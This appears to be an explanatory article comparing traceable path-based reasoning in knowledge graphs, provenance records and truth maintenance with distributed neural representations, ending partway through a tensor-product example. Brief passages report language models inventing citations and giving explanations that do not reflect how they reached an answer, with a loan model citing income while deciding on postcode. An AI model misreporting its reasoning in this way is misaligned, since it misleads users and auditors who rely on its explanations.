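# Path-based and traceable models of reasoning compared with neural network representations

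## Reasoning as a route through a graph and as a pattern of activations

Path-based reasoning is inference by following explicit links from one concept to the next, so the route can serve as a record of how a system reached its answer. A neural network instead turns its input into numbers, passes them through many weighted connections and produces an answer from the resulting numbers. An individual number inside the network does not usually represent a step in the reasoning. Path-based models developed from the semantic networks of the 1960s and are still used in search engines' knowledge graphs. Neural networks underlie today's language models.

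One question is enough to show how each model works: "What currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris?"

### Walking the graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities or concepts, such as Paris or Euro, and its labelled links are relations, such as capital_of. A link and the nodes at its ends form a triple, made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Links have a direction. The survey *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) gives the example "Klara, worksAt, BMW", which a program can follow from Klara to BMW but not back, unless someone adds a link for the reverse relation.

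The question about Paris needs two triples:

- (Paris, capital_of, France)
- (France, currency, Euro)

The capital_of triple ends at France and the currency triple begins there, so the two form a path. The path connects Paris to the Euro even if no triple in the graph joins them directly.

Guu, Miller and Liang (2015) define the procedure exactly in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*. A path query consists of a starting entity and a sequence of relations to follow, here Paris/capital_of/currency. The walk begins with the set {Paris}. Each step replaces the current set with every entity that the next relation reaches from any of its members, so capital_of gives {France} and currency then gives {Euro}. The final set is the answer.

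This makes the walk easy to check but also rather rigid. If the graph also held (France, currency, French franc), for France's currency before the euro, the answer would be {Euro, French franc}, and the procedure would have no way to choose between them. If the graph held no currency for France, the answer would be the empty set. Such gaps are common. Guu and colleagues mention that in May 2015 Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, had an entry for Abraham Lincoln's son Tad but no ethnicity for him. Editors can't easily fill every gap by hand because the graphs can be very large. The largest one in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) is a benchmark based on Wikidata, with 17,137,181 links of 535 types among 2,500,604 entities.

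Rules fill some of the gaps. A rule is a path pattern with variables in place of entities, from which a program may infer a new triple. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) likewise builds its rules on graph patterns with variables. For the running example, a rule might read: if (X, capital_of, Y) and (Y, currency, Z), then (X, local_currency, Z). It applies to Tokyo and the yen as well as to Paris. Shapiro (1978), in *Path-Based and Node-Based Inference in Semantic Networks*, called this path-based inference: a program infers a link between two nodes because a specified path already joins them. One of Shapiro's rules infers "father of" from a "parent of" link that starts from someone male. Another makes "east of" transitive, so that a chain of such links counts as one. Checking such a rule takes little computation, since the program only has to find out whether the path exists, but the rules are limited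 in what they can express. "Every man loves some woman" is not a statement about a path between two given nodes, so Shapiro needed a kind of rule that takes more computation.

### Adding vectors

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, learned during training to represent an entity, a relation or a word. TransE, a model that Guu and colleagues adapt to path queries, treats a relation as a displacement, so adding its vector to the first entity's vector should give a result close to the second entity's vector. The two-dimensional vectors below are invented for illustration. Real embeddings have many more dimensions.

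Paris (1, 0) + capital_of (0, 2) + currency (3, 1) = (4, 3)

The model then calculates each entity's distance from (4, 3). Euro, at (4.0, 3.1), is 0.10 away. French franc, at (3.7, 2.8), is √(0.3² + 0.2²) away, or about 0.36. The model returns Euro because it is closer, and French franc is a plausible second choice.

Adding the capital_of vector brings the running total to (1, 2), very near France if France sits at (1.1, 2.0). A person can interpret this as a route through France, but the calculation never looks up the nearest entity or uses the name France, and it can reach the same answer without passing near France. If currency is added before capital_of, the running total is (4, 1), far from France, and the final sum is still (4, 3).

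The method can still work when a fact is missing, because the currency vector is learned from many countries and can be applied to France even if nobody has entered France's currency. It also returns the nearest entity even when the question has no answer. Small errors add up along a path. Guu and colleagues call these cascading errors and reduce them by training the model on whole paths instead of single links.

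The same paper shows that walking a graph is a special case of vector arithmetic, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than it looks. Each entity has its own slot in a long vector. With four entities in the order Paris, France, Euro, French franc, Paris becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Each relation becomes an adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros with a one wherever a link of that type exists. Multiplying the Paris vector by the capital_of matrix gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is France. Multiplying that by the currency matrix gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which is Euro. If several paths led to the same entity, its slot would hold the number of paths. Every intermediate result is readable because each slot stands for a named entity.

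If the vectors have perhaps a few hundred slots instead of millions, and training sets their values, entities have to share slots. This compression forces the model to generalise from one entity to others like it, which lets it guess missing facts. It also means that a slot no longer stands for a single named entity, so the middle step of the reasoning can't be read from the vector.

### Weights and activations in a family tree

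Neural networks generally have this kind of sharing, and a very small one shows it well. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) built a network for kinship, which a graph handles easily. The network used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all and 12 relations, such as father and niece. A graph can store direct links between a boy called Colin and his aunts, or it can derive them by following routes. One route goes from Colin to his mother Victoria, then to her brother Arthur and his wife Margaret, so Margaret is an aunt. A shorter route goes through Colin's father James to James's sister Jennifer, who is also an aunt.

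Hinton's network has an input unit for each person, another for each relation, and an output unit for each person who might be the answer. To ask about Colin's aunts, one switches on the input units for Colin and for aunt. Three layers lie between the inputs and outputs. The first has six units for the person and six for the relation, the second has twelve units, and the third has six. Every unit has an activation between 0 and 1, and every connection has a positive or negative weight. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the connection's weight and adds up the products to get a total x. The unit's activation is then 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, if two inputs with activation 1 arrive through weights of 2 and −1, the total is 1 and the unit's activation is about 0.73.

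The weights start out random, and a procedure called back-propagation repeatedly adjusts them to shrink the difference between the actual output and the desired one. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) introduced the procedure to a wide readership. After Hinton ran 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 kinship facts, the network got all 100 right, with correct answers above 0.8 and everyone else below 0.2. Of the four facts it had never seen, it got all of them right in one run and three in another. Four test cases are far too few to measure reliability, but they show that the network had done more than memorise a list.

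The six units for the person show how the network managed this. Each person was a separate unit in the input, so the input carried no information about who resembled whom. Yet after training, one of the six units distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded generation (with a middling activation for the middle generation), and a third encoded the branch of the family. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because a word like "aunt" already fixes the sex of the answer. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place in the other tree had similar patterns, and what the network learned about one carried over to the other. In all four test cases, the correct person's counterpart in the other family also became slightly active.

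Hinton describes such a network as working through micro-inferences. For example, a unit might become active when the person is old and the relation joins people of the same age, and then push the output towards old people. Each micro-inference contributes to many facts but determines none of them alone, because the answer comes from all of them acting together. The design does not require the network to pass through Victoria and Arthur to reach Margaret.

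In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with local representation, where one unit stands for one thing, as a node does in a graph. To show the advantage of distributed representation, the paper gives the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. The weight changes automatically affect what the network infers about gorillas, because the two animals have similar patterns. In a graph, adding a link from the chimpanzee node leaves the gorilla node unchanged until another process spreads the information.

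A triple is either in the store or not, and an editor can point to it, date it or delete it. It is harder to keep a record of facts in a distributed memory, because a pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere. The weights recreate the pattern when a cue arrives, and each weight also helps to recreate many others. Hinton and colleagues concluded that there is no sharp distinction between genuine memory and plausible reconstruction, since the same process produces both.

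### Semantic networks, spreading activation and connectionism

The graph model owes much to the computer scientist M. Ross Quillian. In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) had a trained person encode dictionary definitions as nodes and labelled links, and wrote a program to compare the meanings of two words. The program searched outwards from the two words in alternation, tagging every node it reached. Each tag named the word where the search had begun and the node's "immediate parent", the node from which the search had just come. When one search met a tag from the other, the program found the path between the two words by following the parents back to each.

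For "cry" and "comfort", the searches in Quillian's program met at "sad", and the program printed in stilted English that crying is, among other things, making a sad sound and that comforting can be making something less sad. A path within a single definition only retrieves what someone had put in, but Quillian counted a path that crosses from one definition into another as inference, because it gives a conclusion that no definition contained. Many such paths were possible. If each node leads to three others, more than 88,000 paths of up to ten nodes leave a single word.

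Psychologists adopted the idea as a theory of human memory. Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, extended Quillian's search to explain findings such as priming, in which people recognise a word such as "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after an unrelated word. In their model, activity starts at one node, passes to its neighbours, and from them to theirs. The links differ in strength. *Spreading activation in nonverbal memory networks* gives the example of raspberry, which has a strong link to blackberry and a weaker one to orange.

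Spreading activation combines the two approaches. The graph is explicit and every node has a name, but the amount of activation that reaches a node depends on much more than one path. Anderson (1983) found that when many links fan out from a node, each carries less activity and retrieval takes longer. Suppose Paris divides its activity equally among links to France, the Seine, the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. France receives a quarter. If Paris is linked to four more landmarks, France receives an eighth. The path from Paris to Euro is still readable and true, but it no longer accounts for the strength of the answer. Hinton and colleagues found it hard to distinguish clearly between spreading activation over local units and distributed representation, since in both cases activating one concept leaves many units active. The combination is still used. *The “LLM World of Words” English free association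 norms* (2025) builds networks from word associations generated by language models and runs spreading activation on them to simulate priming.

Connectionism, which tries to explain thought using networks of simple units, is older than Quillian's work. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of neural circuits in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt followed with the perceptron, an early learning network, in 1958. Interest declined after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the perceptron's limits in 1969, then revived in the 1980s with back-propagation. Hinton, a leading connectionist, and his colleagues argued that distributed representations are a way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks, rather than an alternative to them. But they added that the higher-level scheme may capture only the coarse features of what the underlying units do. If they are right,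 a route through a semantic network can be a fair description of a neural network's reasoning and still omit part of what determined the answer.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether routes can express the reasoning depends partly on logic, as Shapiro's sentence about every man and some woman suggests. It also depends on how much a route must contain to cover a judgement that rests on thousands of weak influences.

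A route shown beside an answer may not be what produced it. One could print "Paris, capital_of, France, currency, Euro" beside the vector sum above, and every link would be correct, although the model never looked up France. The reasoning that a language model writes out may likewise not be what produced its answer, so researchers have searched inside the networks for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts.

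Longer routes are harder for people to check. A reader can check two links about Paris in a moment, but a path of ten links through a graph of 17 million links may be accurate and still give a doctor or a judge no practical way to tell a sound inference from a bad one.

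## What a traceable inference has to record

The line "Paris, capital_of, France, currency, Euro" gives two true facts in the right order. It omits where the facts came from, in which years they held, and whether the program used them to reach its answer. A trace is the stored record of the steps by which a system reached an answer. For someone to check the answer later, the trace has to meet six requirements:

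1. It contains every premise and every step.
2. Each premise has a source.
3. The recorded steps are the ones that produced the answer.
4. Someone else can replay the record and get the same answer.
5. Its terms have a stable meaning.
6. A person can read it.

### How a record can fall short

People leave out premises without noticing. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Almost anyone would guess that the person is smiling, but a program that reasons in formal logic needs six rules of common sense to reach that conclusion. One is that people love their children, and another is that a person's daughter is one of their children. Without the rule about daughters, the program can't apply the first rule. Someone explaining the guess would almost certainly leave out the rule about daughters.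 The omission is harmless here, but a reader who fills gaps automatically may fill one with a false premise.

The source cited for a premise may also not exist. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the reference behind an unexpected answer. The chatbot cited an article in a real journal and attributed it to researchers who had published there, but the article did not exist. The physician discovered this only by looking for the article. A citation is therefore useful only if someone can open the source and find the premise in it.

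The recorded steps can also differ from the ones that produced the answer, as they would if a programmer printed the route through France beside the vector model's answer. Correcting a mistake in the printed route would not change the model's next answer.

An inference can't be replayed if the system has changed and nobody kept the old version. Lenat and Marcus cite a 2023 study in which language models' answers about whether a number was prime shifted from one month to the next, so the models must have changed. Replaying a language model's answer requires the exact version of the model, the full input, any random choices made along the way and the contents of any database it queried. Replaying a walk through a graph requires the graph as it was at the time.

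The meaning of a term can also change over time. Bonn was the capital of West Germany until 1990, and Germany has since adopted the euro. If a graph stores these facts without dates as (Bonn, capital_of, Germany) and (Germany, currency, Euro), a path through them leads to the conclusion that Bonn is the capital of a country that uses the euro, which has never been true. Ordinary sentences can be ambiguous even when every word keeps its meaning. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same form, but all Swedes share a king and do not all share a mother. Formal logic gives the two sentences different formulas, whereas a trace in English leaves the reader to work out which reading is meant.

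A complete record can be hard to read. Lenat and Marcus want explanations to be as concise as the situation allows and to leave out what the user already knows, but a formal argument can run to a hundred steps. One solution is to store the full record and show a summary that the reader can expand at any step.

A record can meet all six requirements and still lead to a false answer. Rules such as "people love their children" are only usually true, and Lenat and Marcus warn that errors become more likely in a long chain of such rules. If each of ten steps holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten hold about 60% of the time. A critic can use the record to find the weak step.

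### Provenance polynomials

Provenance is the record of the source facts and rules behind an answer, and database theory has an exact notation for it. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) labels each source fact with a letter and each answer with a polynomial in those letters. Multiplied letters stand for facts used together in one derivation, and added terms stand for alternative derivations.

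Suppose the question is whether Paris is the capital of a country that uses the euro, and a database holds four facts:

- a: Paris is the capital of France
- b: France uses the euro
- d: France is in the eurozone
- e: the eurozone uses the euro

One derivation combines a and b. Another combines a, d and e. The provenance of the answer is therefore

ab + ade

Setting a fact's letter to 0 deletes that fact. Deleting b leaves ade, so the answer still follows through the eurozone. Deleting a turns both terms into 0, so the answer no longer follows. Writing the polynomial as a(b + de) shows that both derivations depend on a.

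A plain list of the facts involved, {a, b, d, e}, would not show this. Green and colleagues give an example in which two answers draw on the same two database rows, r and s, so a list would give {r, s} for both. The first answer has the provenance 2s² + rs, which means that it has three derivations, two that use row s twice and one that uses both rows. The second has the provenance 2r² + rs. If row r proves unreliable and someone deletes it, the first answer survives as 2s² and the second disappears.

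Setting every letter to 1 in the same polynomial, ab + ade, gives 2, the number of derivations. Substituting probabilities for the letters doesn't work, though. If each of the four facts is independently 90% likely to be true, the polynomial gives 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539, which can't be a probability. The sum counts the overlap between the derivations twice. Treating the letters as events fixes this, with multiplication meaning "both happen" and addition meaning "at least one happens". The answer is derivable if a is true and either b is true or both d and e are. The chance of that is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.19), or about 88%.

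A semiring is a set of values with rules for addition and multiplication like those of school algebra, but it doesn't need subtraction. Green and colleagues prove that for any semiring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, evaluating the polynomial gives the same result as rerunning the query on data marked with the semiring's values. A database can therefore calculate the polynomial once and use it to count derivations, delete facts or apply a new policy on which sources to trust. Green and colleagues had trust and deletion in mind for ORCHESTRA, a project in which separate databases share data.

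Recursive rules complicate the notation because they can produce infinitely many derivations. If road x leads from one town to another and road y leads back, a rule that follows one road at a time can show that the second town is reachable by taking x, or x, then y, then x again, and so on. The provenance is the infinite sum x + x²y + x³y² + …. The paper treats such sums as formal power series and gives algorithms that determine whether a sum is finite and, if it is not, calculate how many derivations any given term stands for.

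A provenance polynomial still records less than a full trace. It loses the order of the steps, since ab equals ba, and it includes rules only if someone assigns them letters too. It also covers every derivation the query allows. But a program that stops at its first success may have used only a and b, in which case the route through the eurozone supports the answer but did not produce it.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when a premise falls

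A program that builds new conclusions on old ones needs a way to identify which ones to withdraw when a fact changes. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stores each inference that a separate problem solver draws, along with its justification, meaning the premises behind it. Such a system marks every statement either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed), as De Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*.

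In the Paris example, the conclusion has two stored justifications, {a, b} and {a, d, e}. If an editor withdraws b, the first justification fails but the second still holds, so the conclusion stays in. If the editor then withdraws e, the second justification fails too and the conclusion goes out. Anything that depended only on that conclusion also goes out, such as the advice that a visitor from Berlin need not change money. The system can trace these changes through the stored justifications, so the problem solver does not have to repeat its reasoning about currencies.

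A justification can also depend on the absence of evidence. A program might infer that a shop in Paris accepts cash unless it has evidence to the contrary. If it then learns that a sign on the door rules out cash, it withdraws the conclusion, even though the facts that supported it still hold. A complete record of such an inference therefore has to include what the program did not find.

The same records help when the program runs into a contradiction. In one of de Kleer's puzzles, three variables x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, and each value needs a long calculation. The result for y has to differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which undoes the latest choice after each contradiction, takes 14. Eight of these are easy to avoid, because some repeat earlier calculations and others try a new value of z when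 the contradiction came from x and y. If the program has recorded what each result depends on, it can reuse old results and go straight back to a choice that contributed to the contradiction.

De Kleer's version labels each statement with all the sets of assumptions under which it holds. The label for the Paris conclusion would contain {a, b} and {a, d, e}, which match the two terms of the polynomial. When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records that set as a "nogood" and rules out every larger set that contains it. A system like Doyle's has to keep its current beliefs consistent, but de Kleer's can store incompatible assumptions side by side and compare what follows from each.

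This is useful for finding faults in electronic circuits, one of the tasks that led de Kleer to the idea. The program assumes that each component works, predicts what the circuit will do and compares its predictions with measurements. If a prediction contradicts a measurement, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, so the fault lies among the components those assumptions cover. However, labels can become enormous, since 20 assumptions can combine in more than a million ways.

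Either kind of system can store only what the problem solver reports. De Kleer traced some difficulties to problem solvers that used the stored justifications to decide what to do next without reporting it. His remedy was a protocol that requires the problem solver to report all such decisions.

By the time a program withdraws a conclusion, someone may already have acted on it. Lenat and Marcus suggest that in critical applications an AI might need to tell people when it retracts an earlier answer. To do that, the system also needs a record of who received which answer. The weights of a neural network contain no record of which facts support each conclusion, so when a fact changes there is no list of conclusions to withdraw.

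### Faithful and plausible explanations

Truth maintenance works only if the stored justification is the one the system used to reach its conclusion. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and plausible if people find it convincing. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers in natural language processing should distinguish the two. In their view, people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because people don't know what happened inside the model. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

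An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. A complete printout of a network's weights and activations is faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing or even be able to use it. The route through France printed beside the vector sum is plausible but unfaithful. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, point out a similar weakness in large language models. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the reply may explain a different solution or be made up.

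A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do more harm than no explanation. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation gives low income as the reason. The applicant finds a better-paid job, applies again and gets another refusal. An auditor who reads the explanation would see nothing wrong, because low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. To expose the problem, the auditor has to change only the income in the application and see whether the decision changes.

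### How a system found its answer

A justification trace records the premises and steps that support an answer. A search trace records how the system came to try those steps and not others. Quillian's program for comparing words produced both. Its tags formed a search trace, and the path it printed was the justification trace.

Tudor and colleagues use a reasoner called s(CASP), which starts from a question and works backwards through rules to the facts that would answer it. The justification it returns is the trace of the successful derivation, without the failed attempts. The program can also turn this trace into ordinary language or an interactive web page.

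The justification is enough to check whether an answer follows from its premises. Proof checkers, programs that verify mathematical proofs, accept a proof without any record of how someone found it. Checking one solution to de Kleer's puzzle takes three calculations, however many the program needed to find it.

Recording the search matters more when a program finds nothing. If a medical program reports no known interaction between two drugs, it may have ruled one out, or it may have run out of time. Lenat and Marcus likewise distinguish being unable to conclude something from being able to conclude that it is false. When a query fails, s(CASP) returns a derivation of the query's negation, which justifies the negative answer. The derivation shows what follows from the program's rules, but those rules may omit a drug interaction discovered after they were written.

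Recording the search also matters when good arguments support more than one conclusion. Suppose a diagnostic program could support either of two diagnoses and stops after finding the first. Its justification may be complete and faithful, but the doctor still won't learn that the other diagnosis was possible. A search trace would show that the program had never considered it, but search traces quickly become too long to read.

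### Asking why until the answers run out

Lenat and Marcus put explanation first among the 16 capabilities they think a trustworthy AI should have. A user should be able to ask "Why is that?" repeatedly and get increasingly basic knowledge, until the answers reach first principles or facts that the system takes as given. Each fact and rule along the way should have a known source. They acknowledge that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but point out that people do expect it in science and in important decisions in areas such as healthcare and finance.

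Lenat and Marcus's example of a smiling parent shows what happens when someone keeps asking a program "why". The parent is smiling because they are happy, and they are happy because someone they love has accomplished something significant. They love her because she is their child and people love their children. If asked "why" once more, the program can only give a rule that someone typed in. Cyc, the store of common-sense knowledge that Lenat's company built by hand, records the source of each such rule. But Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc's staff worked out rules partly by introspection, so the recorded source of the final premise may be an employee who found it obvious.

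What a traceable inference has to record depends on which premises it may take as given. If any named premise is acceptable, a logic program or a database can meet the requirement. If each premise needs its own support, the reasons must go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at something unsupported, a problem philosophers have long recognized. Mathematicians stop at axioms and state them, which at least lets a reader see what the proof takes for granted.

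People do worse than a database on most of this. Few could say where they learned that barns have roofs, and nobody can list the steps they take to recognise a friend's face. Lenat and Marcus add that people revise old conclusions inconsistently when they learn something new, and that they keep more outdated ones as they age. When people give reasons for a decision, there is usually no record to check those reasons against.

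No reasoner meets the requirement on every subject. A scientist or an accountant can come close on a narrow subject by writing down sources and steps while working. Someone else can then check the result from the notes, without access to that person's brain. Some of the judgements behind the work, such as which experiment seemed worth trying, will still be missing from the notes.

### Event logs under the EU AI Act

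Traceability has a more modest meaning in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The current wording of *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. They should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

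The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database checked, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

If such a system picked out the wrong person, an investigator could use the log to find out when it ran, which image led to the match and who confirmed it. If the provider had also kept the versions of the model and database used, the investigator could try to replay the match. But the log need not show why the network treated the two faces as the same, because Article 12 does not require a record of premises or inference steps. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not set a minimum list of what to log. According to a practical guide from the aai-institute, the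 Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

A log and a trace of reasoning can therefore exist without each other. A mathematician's handwritten proof may contain every step of an inference but no record of events, and a biometric system may log every event the law requires without recording the reason for any match.

As of December 2026, the duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and recruitment. For AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The reasons listed in the regulation for the change include late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

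Systems already on the market before these dates come under the rules only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their designs change. The amendments set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change the wording of Article 12, but they allow the European Commission to limit how the article applies to some AI systems in products, where other EU safety law already gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects.

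## What theory says about expressive power and the cost of a full record

A record can contain only what its notation can express. A path consists of two-place relations such as capital_of, each leading from one named thing to another, and many ordinary statements do not fit that form.

### What a single path leaves out

If a graph has no link showing that John is a student, either he isn't one or nobody recorded that he is. Databases often treat every missing fact as false, an approach called the closed world assumption. This works well for a university's list of current students but badly for an incomplete encyclopedia. A path contains only links that exist, so it can't record that John is not a student unless someone adds a separate relation for that.

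Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give three further examples: either Bill or George is a parent of Sue, Bill has at least one male cousin, and all of George's friends have children. The first statement leaves open which man is the parent, the second who the cousin is, and the third whether George has any friends at all. They conclude that the power of logic lies largely in what it lets people leave unsaid. They compare a database to a map, which can't show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which one.

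Beliefs about beliefs cause a different problem. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Ukraine hoping that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to do something. Ukraine's hope concerns a statement that contains another statement, so a link from Ukraine to a single entity can't express it. If an editor added Putin's plan to the graph as an ordinary triple, a program would treat the plan as a fact.

Some facts have too many parts for a single link between two nodes. For example, the fact that John's grade in the course cs100 was 85 relates a person, a course and a number. Levesque and Brachman describe the usual solution, which is to create a node for the grade and link it to all three. A program that follows links from John to the grade node to 85 still has to check the link to cs100, or it may return John's grade in another course.

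Conclusions often need several premises at once. In Lenat and Marcus's example of the smiling parent, a program can conclude that the parent is happy only if it establishes that the parent loves the daughter and knows she took her first step, and that a first step is significant. Each premise has its own chain of support, and no single chain leads to the conclusion.

A path can also consist entirely of true links yet support no interesting conclusion. Levesque and Brachman mention one that connects an elephant called Clyde to Jimmy Carter: Clyde is an elephant, elephants like peanuts best, and peanuts were the main product of Carter's farm. The path shows how the two nodes are connected but implies nothing about Clyde's dealings with Carter.

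### Converging graphs, hypergraphs and logic

In a converging graph, several arrows can lead to the same conclusion, so the graph needs a mark to show whether the premises are all necessary or each enough alone. Provenance polynomials use multiplication for the first case and addition for the second. A hypergraph needs no such mark, because one link can join any number of nodes. A single link can run from the three premises about the parent to the conclusion that the parent is happy, and another can join John, cs100 and 85.

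Neither kind of graph can express "every" or "some" on its own. First-order logic uses variables to express these, and it also adds "not" and "or". The statement about George's friends becomes "for every x, if x is a friend of George, then there is some y such that y is a child of x". Shapiro's sentence about every man loving some woman has a similar form. Nested beliefs need more than first-order logic. Lenat and Marcus consider first-order logic too weak for everyday communication, and Cyc's language also allows statements about other statements.

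### Why inference slows

Levesque and Brachman illustrate the cost with a table of university courses. Suppose a complete table lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. To find out how many there are, a program counts the rows. Now suppose the university has other computer science courses, and all anyone knows about them is this:

- csc148 or csc149, or both, are computer science courses.
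- No computer science course except csc373 has an odd number.

If there are no other candidates, the answer is three, but the program can't get it by counting rows. It has to infer that csc149 isn't a computer science course, because its number is odd, and that csc148 must therefore be one.

Each either-or fact can double the number of cases to consider, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), each case is a system of equations to solve, and 30 either-or facts produce about a billion systems. Good methods can skip many cases, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every problem.

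Deciding whether a conclusion follows is co-NP-complete for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Full first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can always tell whether a conclusion follows. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may run forever if it doesn't.

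Levesque and Brachman's trade-off is that the more a language can express, the harder it can be to reason in it correctly. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, call this difficulty "perilously sensitive" to very small changes in the language. They study a small language for descriptions such as "a person whose every friend is a doctor", where the task is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the basic language, an algorithm can do this in time proportional to the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding one operator, which allows phrases such as "every male friend", makes the task at least as hard as any co-NP problem. Such phrases contain an implicit "or": if every male friend is a doctor, then each friend is either not male or a doctor.

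Most systems that have to answer quickly therefore use a restricted language, such as a knowledge graph, although Cyc keeps an expressive one and relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners for speed. Levesque and Brachman acknowledge that a general theorem prover may work well on most questions. A mathematician might let one run for months on an open problem, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining can't wait. Doyle and Patil argued against restricted languages. Their main point, as Lowd (2003) summarises it in *Doyle & Patil, "Two Theses of Knowledge Representation"*, is that a system's usefulness depends on more than how long its worst query takes. For example, a fast system is little use to a doctor if its language can't express the patient's condition.

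A full record of reasoning can also be very long. A proof by cases has to cover every case, and it may not always be possible to shorten the proof by combining cases. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes NP and co-NP differ. If they do, then in every proof system, some valid conclusions built only from "and", "or" and "not" have no proof of manageable length, even though each line of a proof is easy to check.

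### Fodor and Pylyshyn's case for structured symbols

Logic and knowledge graphs build statements from reusable parts. For example, the triples (John, loves, Mary) and (Mary, loves, John) contain the same three parts in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human thought must have this kind of structure too, and that connectionist networks lacked it.

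Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think related ones. No English speaker can understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might, because they could learn each phrase separately. If the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules, anyone who can think one can also think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals, and were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

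They contrast two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has one node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The labels are only for people reading the diagram. No part of the first node stands for A, and the machine would run the same way if someone swapped the labels. Its designer could include this connection but leave out the one from "A and B and C" to A, so the machine might draw one inference and not the other. The classical machine instead follows a rule about form. It writes P whenever "P and Q" appears, however long or complicated P is.

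They argued that spreading a concept over many units does not solve the problem, because the units need not be meaningful parts of a thought. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on the features John-as-agent, loves and Mary-as-patient. To add "Bill hates Sally", it switches on Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. But these six features equally describe John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. The designer could add a feature for each combination, such as being the person who loves Mary, but the number of features would then approach the number of possible sentences.

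Inference also requires the parts to keep the same meaning across premises. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, because "slower than" is the same relation in both premises. Smolensky had suggested that a concept's representation in a network varies with context, so its meanings in different contexts are only similar. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had defined a similarity strong enough to guarantee the conclusion.

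They did not deny that a network could process structured symbols, since any network that can imitate a general-purpose computer can do so. But they would then regard the symbolic system as the theory of thought and the network as the hardware it runs on.

### Smolensky's tensor products

*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a way to store structure in a distributed representation. The method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In the string "aba", the roles are the first, second and third positions, and the fillers are a, b and a. Each role and filler is a vector. The method binds a filler to its role by taking their tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds the bindings together to represent the whole structure.

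A small example can keep "loves" fixed and store only who loves whom. The vectors are invented for illustration:

- John = (1, 2)
- Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (1, 1)
- loved = (1, −1)

For "John loves Mary", the two bindings and their sum are:

- John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- Mary as loved: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)
- Sum: (4, −2, 3, 1)

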